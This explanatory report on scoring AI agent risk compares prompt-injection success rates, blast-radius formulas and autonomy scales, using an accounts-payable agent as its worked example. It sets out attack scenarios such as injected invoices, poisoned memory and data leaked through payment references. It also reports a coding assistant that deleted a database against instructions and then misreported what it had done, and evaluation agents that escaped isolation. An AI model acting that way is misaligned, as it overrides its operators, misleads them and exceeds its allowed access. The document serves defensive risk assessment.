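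Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Those advantages support the claim, but the rates may still be too low for the skilled attackers a company has to worry about, because they average over hundreds of participants, many of whom were presumably not very good at this. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, success rates rose to 53 percent for the most susceptible model and 2.5 percent for Opus 4.5. The most susceptible model was no longer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been by far the easiest target in the competition.

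Some of the most recent figures come from system cards, the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results on a benchmark of strong attacks from Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2026 competition. VentureBeat reports figures from the Opus 4.6 system card, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of several newer models.

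| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2026 competition | 0.5% | Not given | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5 | Replay of attacks that had worked before | 2.5% | Not given | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
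| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect-injection benchmark | Not given | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |

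The single-attempt rates in the three rows for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of nine. For Opus 4.6, the rate ranges from 0 to 78.6 percent depending on the environment. Opus 5 also has no single rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, while some attacks still succeeded in the general benchmark.

Comparing companies by their own documents is even harder. A 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published results by type of environment and number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic deserves credit for the detail, but it is reporting on its own product, and the benchmark on which its models lead appears in its own system card.

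This is a problem for a fixed exploitability score. Suppose the company switches its accounts-payable agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5. If the benchmark is any guide, the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts would fall tenfold, from one in five to one in fifty. The CVSS ratings would not change, because anyone could still email the agent and nobody else would have to take part. The threat multiplier would not change either, because a proof of concept would still exist. The AIVSS score would therefore stay the same unless the assessor revised some other input, such as the factor for mitigations.

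Replacing the ratings with a success rate would only partly fix this. The rate would need to come with the model version, environment, number of attempts and date, and would still describe a benchmark, not the company's own agent. The published rates are more useful for comparing models within one test than for predicting how often a real attack will succeed. In the 2026 competition, the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, which gives some reason to trust such comparisons.

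### Many steps, and failures with no attacker

A small chance of failure at each step can add up over a long task. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members, express this with a per-step hazard *h*, the probability that any one step is harmful. The chance that a step is harmless is 1 − *h*. If steps are independent, the chance that all *T* of them are harmless is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

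1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* = 0.001, the result is 9.5 percent over 100 steps and 18.1 percent over 200.

Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps never quite doubles this probability. If the chance of harm over *T* steps is *p*, the chance over twice as many is 2*p* − *p*², which is close to double when *h* is very small. The formula therefore doesn't support their statement that the probability rises "super-linearly at small *h*", meaning that it more than doubles. Risk could grow faster if *h* itself rose during a task, for example because early errors corrupted the agent's memory, but that would be a different model.

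The formula also fits repeated attacks badly. On the benchmark of strong attacks, 4.7 percent of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt were independent and had that chance, an attacker would succeed about 38 percent of the time within 10 attempts and 99 percent within 100. The reported figures are 33.6 and 63 percent. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, where further attempts add little. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would overstate the success rate at 100 attempts by more than half.

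The hazard is most useful for accidental failures, which the attack metrics don't fit. The rater needs to know how often the agent fails in normal work, which depends on how often a difficult situation comes up and how often the agent mishandles it. Suppose 2 percent of the invoices sent to the accounts-payable agent write decimals in an unfamiliar way, and the agent misreads 5 percent of those. The hazard is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001 per payment. At 20 payments a day, the company has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrong payment in five working days, and the chance passes 50 percent after 693 payments, or about seven weeks.

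The errors may not be independent here either, because a supplier that formats one invoice oddly will probably format the next one the same way. The company might then go longer without an error and afterwards see several at once. Still, it can estimate the two percentages from its own records, whereas it has no comparable records of attacks that nobody has yet tried. Nagaraj and Lee warn that historical rates of harmful actions are based on little data and are unstable, partly because attackers work to make them out of date. The instability largely disappears when there is no attacker, though a new model version can still change the error rate suddenly.

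OWASP applies attack metrics to its example of untraceability, even though the missing logs result from a development flaw and not an attack. It rates both complexity and privileges required as Low because a standard user can trigger the actions that go unlogged. Those ratings describe who could trigger the flaw, but they don't show what share of actions goes unlogged.

An attack success rate of 0.1 percent is more worrying than an accident rate of 0.1 percent, because an attacker can repeat the attempt, copy wording that worked elsewhere and aim for the largest payment. An accident affects whichever invoice happens to be next, but it can still be severe. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. OWASP argues, according to Help Net Security,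 that the permissions behind this failure are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. A company could therefore reduce both risks by tightening those permissions, but it would have to estimate their likelihoods separately, using ordinary tasks to test for accidents and hostile input to test for attacks.

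## Impact and blast radius: autonomy, data sensitivity and actuation scope

If the invoice attack succeeds, or the agent misreads a decimal point, the company's loss depends on the harm done per payment or record, how many of them the agent can reach, and how much of the damage the company can undo.

Nagaraj and Lee combine these in a formula adapted from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money it would lose, and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they propose

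expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability is the one that grows with the number of steps the agent takes. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Severity allows for recovery:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ (psi) is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose the company has a 60 percent chance of noticing a diverted $10,000 payment in time to call its bank, and the bank can recover the money in half of those cases. Then ψ is 0.3 and the severity is $7,000 per payment. An attack that diverted 20 payments would cost $140,000 on average.

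Showing the components separately helps, because a manager who sees only the $140,000 can't tell whether to negotiate a faster recall procedure with the bank or lower the payment limit. The units can also differ. The accounts-payable agent can lose money and leak bank details, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed record into dollars. Anyone who adds the two is making a value judgement that the total doesn't show. A ranking can avoid that judgement when one agent is worse on both money and records. When one agent could lose more money and another could leak more records, somebody has to decide which matters more.

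### Harm that the company cannot undo

ψ is zero for harms that cannot be undone, such as the theft of a dataset or an irrevocable payment. Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that no amount of spending on detection or rollback can bring irreversible harm under a fixed limit. Only prevention can do that, for example by removing the agent's ability to take the action.

The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This holds for the accounts-payable agent's daily log review, which happens after the money has left, but not for an approval step before the payment. So the result is mostly a reason to check when a control acts, and human review can still be useful against irreversible harm. Even the daily log review can stop further payments, though it can't recover money already sent.

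Some scoring schemes build reversibility into their ratings of tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a preprint on managing agents in financial institutions, sort tools into four classes:

| Tool class | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse query |
| Reads external data | 1.0 | Market data feed |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Writing a draft |
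| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Wire transfer |

The wire transfer deserves its high weight. But a query that returns 4,000 sets of bank details gets the lowest weight in the table, one-fifth the weight of writing a draft, even though a leak of those details would be permanent. The query looks harmless if "irreversible" refers only to changes, because reading changes nothing in the database. The separate impact score doesn't correct this, because it gives its lowest rating, 1 out of 10, to an agent that only retrieves information. A better scheme would weight each tool by whether the company can undo the worst result of using it, which for sensitive data is disclosure.

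### How data sensitivity and actuation scope combine

Ghosh and colleagues derive blast radius from data sensitivity and actuation scope. The two interact, so an assessor can't rate them separately and add the results. An agent can leak only data it can read, and the actions available through its tools limit how much of that data could get out and what the agent could alter or spend.

Suppose each payment made by the accounts-payable agent carries a free-text reference of 140 characters, and one supplier's bank details take up 35. A payment to the attacker could then carry four suppliers' details. If the attacker received all 20 of a day's payments, 80 of the 4,000 sets of details that the agent can read would leave the company before the log review. If the agent also had a tool for answering emails, it could send all 4,000 in one message. The extra tool would increase the number of details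 exposed fiftyfold, even though the agent could read only the same data as before.

If the database also held the suppliers' tax numbers, a leak would still affect 4,000 suppliers, but each would be worse off. Strictly, then, sensitivity belongs with severity per item. Ghosh and colleagues include it in "blast radius", which is fine as long as the assessor doesn't raise both ratings for the same tax numbers.

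A more detailed rubric comes from Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They rate agents on twelve dimensions from Low to High, and six of these concern impact directly:

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or "crown-jewel" | Medium, or High if the law protects some of the bank details |
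| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or modifies content | Executes transactions | High |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems | High, if the bank counts as a third party |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | Whole enterprise or the public | Medium by who uses it, High by who could suffer |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | Medium or High, depending on the bank |
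| Data egress paths | Constrained | Several, controlled | Several tools or external paths | Low, unless payments carry free text |

Only action authority can be rated unconditionally. The blast radius rating depends on whose harm the assessor considers, because one department uses this agent but the 4,000 suppliers are outside the company.

Liu and colleagues appear to underrate a similar case. They define a transaction agent by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, but their sample profile rates its action authority Low, which their rubric defines as read-only or advisory. The profile also gets Low for reach, blast radius and reversibility, and ends up in the middle risk tier. Raising action authority to High would put it in the top tier, because the framework requires only one High rating. They describe the profiles as illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective,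 but it is a bad sign that they appear to have misapplied their own rubric to one of their seven examples.

### Estimating the blast radius

An assessor can replace such labels with a count, in four steps:

1. List every credential the agent holds and every tool it can call.
2. Follow what each one can read and write. The permissions on the account matter here, since a tool's description may cover only its intended use.
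3. Add the agents and systems that act on this agent's output or take instructions from it, and repeat the exercise for each of them.
4. Count the records, accounts or money within reach before somebody would step in, and keep a separate total for each.

Tracing which other agents a failure can affect is the easiest part to get wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj model the agents as a graph, with an arrow from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. They define the blast radius of a failure as every agent reachable by following the arrows from the failed one.

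In a simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution, the agent that executes trades fails its behavioural test. Six others depend on it, directly or indirectly, so the system blocks them, and the remaining ten keep running. One of the six only formats reports. It takes input from an agent that sends alerts, which takes input from an agent that monitors position limits, which relies on the trading agent. A reviewer who checked only the trading agent's direct connections would have missed the report formatter's dependence on it.

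Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that their quarantine always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failed one. This follows almost immediately from their rule, which blocks any agent with a failed or blocked agent upstream. The quarantine therefore covers every connection declared in the graph, but harm can also spread through undeclared ones, such as a shared password.

The arrows are also better for tracing bad output than for tracing attacks. Suppose the accounts-payable agent called a separate banking agent to send its payments. The arrow would run from the banking agent to the accounts-payable agent, which depends on it. But an attacker who took over the accounts-payable agent could send instructions to the banking agent, even though it doesn't count as downstream. To trace an attack, the assessor has to follow instructions as well as output.

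The accounts-payable agent can currently make 20 payments of up to $10,000 before the daily review, so the exposure is 20 × $10,000, or $200,000. If the company required approval for payments above $1,000, the agent could send at most $1,000 at a time on its own, and the exposure would drop to $20,000.

| Arrangement | Largest payment without approval | Payments before the review | Money exposed | Bank details the agent can read |
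|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $10,000 | 20 | $200,000 | 4,000 |
| Approval above $1,000 | $1,000 | 20 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| Approval above $1,000, no cap on number | $1,000 | 200, for example | $200,000 | 4,000 |

Approval of large payments does nothing for the bank details, so a company worried about its suppliers' privacy would need a different control.

The $20,000 figure also depends on a cap on the number of payments. If 20 is only the usual number of invoices, an attacker could send 200 small ones and get the whole $200,000. The limit on each payment needs to be combined with a limit on the number of payments or on the daily total.

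The calculation also assumes that the approver catches every fraudulent payment. If the attacker tried 20 payments of $10,000 and the approver wrongly passed one in ten, an average of $20,000 would get through, as much as the attacker could get from 20 payments small enough to escape approval. The worst case would still be $200,000. Every figure in the table assumes that the problem is found at the daily review. If finding it took a second day, the exposure would double.

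These are upper limits, and most incidents would cost less. An attack on a single invoice costs at most $10,000 unless the planted instruction also affects how the agent handles the other invoices.

### Declared and actual reach

The count is only as accurate as the list of permissions it is based on. Nagaraj and Lee compare an agent's unused permissions to an unused line of credit. Banks treat part of such a line as money already lent, because a borrower in trouble may draw on it. Similarly, an attack can activate permissions and routes to higher privileges that the agent never uses in normal work. They call the adjustment for this unused access a capability conversion factor and expect it to be highest under attack.

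Suppose the accounts-payable agent's database account can edit vendor records, although none of its tasks require this. An attacker could get the agent to change the bank account stored for a large supplier. Every later payment to that supplier would go to the attacker. A check that compared the invoice with the vendor record might find nothing wrong, and the daily review would show ordinary payments to a known supplier. The $200,000 ceiling would no longer hold, because it depended on somebody noticing within a day. Any conversion factor for this permission would be a guess, so it would be easier to count the permission in full or, better, to remove it.

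An agent's actual reach can far exceed its declared reach. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

An estimate of one of these agents' blast radius based on the test's design would have included only the agent and its test environment, but the actual blast radius included an outside company. Following declared connections could not have revealed this, because the agents were not supposed to have any.

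The incident can't be used to set a multiplier for ordinary business software, because these agents were working on cyber tasks and an agent that pays bills has less reason to look for a way out. But it does show that claims of isolation need testing. The company could have someone work from inside the agent's environment, with the agent's credentials, and try to reach systems that should be off limits.

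Reach may depend partly on the model. A more capable model may be able to do more with the same credentials, for instance by finding a password in a file. If so, a company that switches to a more capable model that better resists prompt injection could lower its exploitability while raising its blast radius.

### Four ways to rate autonomy

An agent's autonomy level includes its approval rules and log reviews. Most frameworks rate autonomy on a separate scale, but their criteria differ.

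OWASP gives an agent 0 if a human is always in the loop, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical or test settings, and 1 if it acts alone in production or critical systems. Narayanan and Nagaraj use five levels:

1. A person approves every action.
2. A person can object, but the action goes ahead after a set time.
3. A person reviews the logs daily.
4. The agent escalates exceptions, and nobody reviews routine actions.
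5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

Liu and colleagues assess autonomy on two scales. Their rubric has three tiers: a person approves every action, a person can intervene, or nobody oversees the agent in real time. They also use a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* presents the Agentic Autonomy Framework, which has four levels, from 0 to 3. Ghosh and colleagues build on this framework. The controls NVIDIA lists for agents include manual approval of sensitive actions and taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a workflow. This suggests that approval is a control added at a given level and doesn't define the level.

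| Scale | Accounts-payable agent now | With approval above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS autonomy factor (0, 0.5 or 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj (1 to 5) | 3 | 3 |
| TrustX ARC rubric (1 to 3) | 3 | 3, or arguably 2 |
| TrustX ARC user roles (1 to 5) | 5, observer | 4, approver |
| NVIDIA (0 to 3) | Probably 3 | Probably 3 |

The approval rule cuts the money exposed by 90 percent, but only the autonomy rating on the scale of user roles clearly changes. The other ratings stay the same because the agent still makes small payments alone, in production, with a daily review. They describe its autonomy fairly, but an autonomy rating can't replace an estimate of how much money the agent could lose.

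The same agent also scores in the middle of one scale and at the top of others. Narayanan and Nagaraj give credit for the daily review, whereas the TrustX rubric counts only real-time oversight. Neither choice is obviously better, because a review within a day helps a good deal against a slow leak through payment references but little against an irrevocable payment.

Even the order of the levels is open to doubt. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale ranks an agent that waits ten minutes for objections before acting as less autonomous than one whose logs somebody reads every day. But if the first agent acts at night, when nobody is there to object, it may in practice have no supervision.

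### How much autonomy agents get in practice

The formal setting may also differ from how people use it. The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for code, where a user can usually revert a bad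 edit. It would be a poor way to supervise irrevocable payments, because the interruption would come too late.

The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These rare long turns matter more than the median for estimating exposure because they give the agent the most time to do damage before a person checks its work.

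Among the tool calls from customers' agents, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Humans were involved in 67 percent of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest.

These averages are reassuring about agents in general but are a poor guide to any particular one. Irreversible actions surely aren't spread evenly, since nearly half the calls came from software engineering, while for the accounts-payable agent every payment might be irreversible. If they were spread evenly, an agent would still have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action in 100 calls. And "in the loop in some way" need not mean that a person approved the action.

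Claude produced the labels, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. It also couldn't see whether customers had reviews further downstream, or whether some actions were simulated. These limits may explain why Claude gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading an average risk of only 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, half the 4.4 it gave to retrieving patients' records. Either many of the trades looked like simulations or the ratings understate financial risk.

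The ratings illustrate that autonomy and impact are separate. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' records scored only 3.2 for autonomy, so a ranking by autonomy would place it below sending reminders.

### Counting autonomy twice

A more autonomous agent takes more steps before anyone checks them. This makes harm more likely, and also more extensive because errors accumulate between checks. A score should reflect both effects, but it is easy to count one of them twice.

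In the earlier example of accidental errors, the accounts-payable agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. At 20 payments a day, it makes 0.02 wrong payments a day on average, and each can cost at most $10,000, so the expected loss is at most $200 a day. An assessor might instead multiply the chance of at least one error in a day, about 2 percent, by the day's exposure of $200,000 and get nearly $4,000. That is about 20 times too high because it counts the 20 payments in both the probability and the exposure.

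For some attacks, the larger figure would be right. If there is a 2 percent chance each day that a planted instruction takes over the agent and diverts all 20 payments, the expected daily loss is $4,000. The assessor has to know whether one failure affects one payment or the whole day's. Nagaraj and Lee avoid the error in principle by defining blast radius as what a single action can reach, but a reader who entered the daily exposure into their formula would still make it.

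Published scoring schemes contain the same problem in less visible forms. Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply an impact score by the autonomy level, but their impact score already reflects autonomy. Their example of the highest impact, 10, is an agent that can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", while an impact of 5 describes recommendations to a human decision-maker. If an assessor gave the accounts-payable agent an impact of 8 and an autonomy level of 3, the product would be 24. Requiring a person to approve every payment would reduce the autonomy level to 1 and the product to 8. But the agent would then resemble the example for an impact of 5, which would reduce the product to 5.

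In AIVSS, a single human approval step can lower the score in three ways. It can reduce the CVSS base score because a person has to take part, reduce the autonomy factor, and count as a mitigation, which cuts the final score by up to a third. An agent's reach can also be counted more than once. In its example of tool misuse, OWASP rates the impact on other systems as High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. It then gives the agent the maximum score both for its access to those tools and for its connections to other agents in the development pipeline.

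In that example, the two factors raise the score only from 9.8 to 9.9, because the base score is already 9.4. For a flaw with a base score of 5.0, they would add almost a full point, enough to move some findings into a higher severity band.

Liu and colleagues ask about autonomy twice but largely avoid the problem, because their result depends mainly on an agent's highest rating, and repeating a question doesn't raise that rating. The drawback is that a second serious weakness doesn't raise it either.

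Assessors who remove all overlap can still underestimate the risk if they treat the remaining factors as independent. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attack can simultaneously make harmful actions more likely, hide the evidence and extend the agent's reach. Suppose that on 97 percent of days the chance of harm is 0.1 percent and the reach is $10,000, while on the other 3 percent an attacker raises them to 50 percent and $200,000. Multiplying the average chance by the average reach gives an expected loss of about $250 a day. Calculating the loss for each kind of day separately, then taking the weighted average, gives about $3,010, nearly all of it from the days with an attack.

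## Prevalence, detection maturity and remediation cost

Two findings with the same severity score can have very different repair priorities. A flaw may be in a single agent or in a component that thousands of companies use. A company might notice the failure within minutes or after a month, and the fix might take an afternoon or require a redesign.

Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agent has estimated three problems:

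| Problem | Chance in a month | Loss if it happens | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected invoice diverts a day's payments | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Poisoned memory diverts payments for three days before anyone notices | 0.5% | $600,000 | $3,000 |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | 30% | $5,000 | $1,500 |

### How common a weakness is

Deployment prevalence matters a great deal when ranking risks for a whole industry. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents like this one, 800 of the agents sometimes pay twice, and 100 would fall for the injected invoice. If each affected company loses as much as this one, duplicate payments cost the industry $1.2 million a month and injected invoices cost it $400,000, so an industry body should warn about duplicates first. But this company has both problems, and injected invoices rank first for it because it expects to lose $4,000 a month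 to them and $1,500 to duplicates, however many other companies are affected.

OWASP's older lists for web applications show the same difference. OWASP's *Top 10 2013 Note About Risks* (2013) states that readers typically don't have to calculate prevalence, because OWASP had averaged statistics from several organisations. The 2017 list rated exploitability, prevalence and detectability from 1 to 3, averaged them to get a likelihood, and multiplied that by technical impact. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) gives injection flaws 3 for exploitability, 2 for prevalence, 3 for detectability and 3 for impact, for a score of 8.0. A company that has found such a flaw in its own application could drop the prevalence rating, which would raise the score to 9.0. A flaw with a prevalence rating of 1 and the same other ratings would score 7.0 on OWASP's list, but also 9.0 at a company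 that had found it.

Prevalence still affects an owner indirectly, because attackers gain more from a component that many systems share. In March 2026, two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models, appeared on the main public index of Python software. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours before the backdoor was removed. Companies needed a list of the components in their own agents to find out whether they were affected, because industry averages don't show which components a particular company uses.

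Good data on the prevalence of software weaknesses were scarce long before AI agents. MITRE's *CWSS v0.8*, which documents a system for scoring types of software weakness, says the 2010 edition of an industry-wide top 25 relied on a survey because very few sources had detailed enough prevalence data. For MITRE's *2011 CWE SANS Top 25*, more than 20 organisations judged each weakness by its prevalence, importance and likelihood of exploitation.

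OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* includes data from 53 agent repositories on GitHub. OWASP collected the data in April 2026, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Coding agents account for 28 of the 53 projects, including the five fastest-growing.

Coding agents make up 53 percent of the projects OWASP tracked, but that is not their share of agents in use. The count gives a project with 100 users the same weight as one with a million, and it omits commercial agents without a public repository. Coding is probably still the most common use, since Help Net Security also cites an analysis by the investment firm a16z that puts it far ahead of other business uses. But none of this shows how common any particular weakness is. Finding out how many payment agents are vulnerable to the injected invoice would require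 testing a sample of them.

### What advisory counts measure

Security advisories, which projects publish about flaws in their own code, come closer to a count of weaknesses, and they are concentrated in a few repositories. The table combines advisory counts from Help Net Security with GitHub star counts from Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow.

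| Project | What it is | Advisories | Stars | Advisories per 10,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 | 183,000 | 3.1 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 | 110,000 | 2.0 |
| AutoGPT | General agent framework | 15 | 183,000 | 0.8 |
| Dify | Platform for building agents | 13 | 137,000 | 0.9 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 | Not given | Unknown |
| Cline | Coding agent | 11 | 62,000 | 1.8 |

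The 11 counted for Cline are CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The press accounts seem to use "CVE" and "advisory" interchangeably, since one reports 22 advisories for Claude Code and the other reports 22 CVEs. Help Net Security leaves Cline out of its top five, although Cline would tie with Roo-Code if the counts are comparable.

Popularity explains some of the clustering. VPN Central reports that advisory volume appears tied to adoption and community activity, not only to autonomy. But n8n has nearly four times as many advisories as AutoGPT, with about the same number of stars. Greater autonomy doesn't explain the difference, because Cyber Security News describes AutoGPT as fully autonomous and n8n as semi-autonomous. n8n is six years old, has had more than 570 releases, and only recently became a platform for agents, so some of its 57 advisories may be unrelated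 to agents.

Differences in scrutiny are harder to correct for. A project without advisories may be safe, or nobody may have looked for flaws, or its developers may fix them without announcing them. Dividing a project's advisory count by its stars adjusts for popularity at best, and may not do even that, because stars don't measure installations. Comparing how dangerous projects are would require searching each one equally hard and comparing the severity of the flaws found.

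The counts are poor evidence that n8n is more dangerous than AutoGPT, but they are more useful for forecasting how much patching a company should expect. Patching alone could be a lot of work, because seven of the 53 projects release updates at least daily. One averaged a release every eight hours, so a company that didn't update it for a month would be about 90 versions behind.

### Two opposite meanings of detection

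Two established ways of ranking risks include a rating for detection, but they run in opposite directions.

Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. An engineer lists the ways each component can fail, with the causes and effects. In the common scored version, the engineer rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A detection rating of 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure, so being hard to detect raises a failure's risk priority number.

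OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Risk* (2017) uses the opposite scale, giving a weakness 3 for detectability if it is easy to detect and 1 if it is difficult. In the worked example in OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), security misconfiguration gets 3 on all three likelihood factors and 2 for impact, so it scores 6.0. If it were difficult to detect, it would score 4.7.

The two methods can therefore rank the same two flaws in opposite orders. Suppose anyone can discover that the accounts-payable agent lacks an account check by sending it an invoice, but a diverted payment shows up in the next log review. A flaw in the agent's memory is hard for outsiders to find, and the operator is unlikely to notice its effects. All other ratings in the table are equal.

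| Method | Ratings that stay the same | Missing account check | Memory flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2017 | Exploitability 2, prevalence 2, impact 3 | Detectability 3, score 7.0 | Detectability 1, score 5.0 |
| FMEA | Severity 8, occurrence 4 | Detection 3, score 96 | Detection 9, score 288 |

Both directions make sense because the ratings describe different events. OWASP's rating covers whether an attacker will find the weakness, which affects the likelihood of an attack. The FMEA rating covers whether the organisation will catch a failure before it does harm, which affects the failure's impact.

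People confuse these two kinds of detection, even within OWASP. In *Risk factors in all categories need rewrite*, a contributor called planetlevel complained that a draft list from OWASP's API security project mostly described how to detect exploits, for instance through logging, when the method called for rating how easily someone could detect the vulnerability. A rater who followed that draft might have given a flaw a higher risk score because the company monitored it well.

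Ghosh and colleagues also do not say whether mature detection raises or lowers risk, though presumably they mean that it lowers it. They explain that detection is hard in agents because a failure often comes from an interaction between the model, its memory and outside services, which makes the cause difficult to trace or reproduce.

An owner can often replace the detection rating with an estimate of how long a failure would go unnoticed. The poisoned memory costs $600,000 because it diverts $200,000 a day for three days. If a better check caught it after one day, the loss would fall to $200,000 and the expected monthly loss would fall from $3,000 to $1,000. The problem would drop from second place to third, behind duplicate payments. Multiplying the loss by a detection rating as well would count the delay twice.

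### The AI Risk Quadrant

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, published on 3 June 2026, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov examined the defences and monitoring of 100 agents, from coding tools to voice agents that take customers' calls. All three list an affiliation with Adversa AI, an agent-security company that says it leads the project, though they call the study independent and vendor-neutral. The contributors also include people from Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST, the US standards agency. Adversa AI stands to gain if buyers conclude that agents are poorly defended, but it has published its formulas, so outsiders can check how they work.

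According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, a pipeline of AI agents collects public documents about each of the 100 agentic products and scores its default configuration on 21 factors. Ten concern the attack surface, six the blast radius and five the defences. Two automated critics check the scores, and people review anything the critics flag and approve the final set. The scores summarise published evidence and don't come from new attacks on the products.

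Neelou and colleagues report that 38 percent of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. A voice agent might issue a refund, or a browser agent submit a payment, within milliseconds, whereas a developer can usually undo a coding agent's edit. The figure is believable and consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8 percent of tool calls appeared irreversible, because an agent that can take such actions may rarely do so. But none of the 21 factors measures timing, and the team lists the time to an irreversible action among the properties it doesn't score. It also publishes no cut-off, so readers can't check which agents belong in the 38 percent.

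They also report that 37 percent of the agents score well on logging but poorly on the four defences that prevent or limit harm. The two groups may overlap, although Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* calls the 38 percent "a further" group.

Good logs can also fail to show what caused an agent's action. Many coding, browser and office agents act under the user's own login, so the log attributes an action to the user even when an attacker's instruction caused it. Agents that manage cloud infrastructure have the strongest monitoring in the study, but it covers the infrastructure and doesn't record why the agent acted.

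#### How common the dangerous combination is

Neelou and colleagues found all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta in 98 percent of the agents, so testing for it would do little to distinguish one agent from another.

The 98 percent applies to a selected group, because Adversa AI excluded products that only chat and those with too little public security evidence. It also defined the conditions broadly, counting any default channel for sending data outside, whatever protections the agent has. The count doesn't establish Neelou and colleagues' claim that for agents with all three properties "one hostile document is enough", since more than 90 percent of attempts failed against even the most vulnerable model in the 2026 competition.

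They also say that some classes, such as contained conversational bots, score lower because they lack a part of the trifecta. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that every agent in eight of the ten classes, including conversational agents, has all three parts.

#### Unverified defences

Neelou and colleagues report that 83 percent of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable. More exactly, public evidence backs only 17 percent of the defence points they awarded. They count published research, code that outsiders can inspect, and documented compliance as public evidence. A vendor's own technical description can earn points but apparently doesn't count as verification. The claims behind the other 83 percent are unproven but may still be true.

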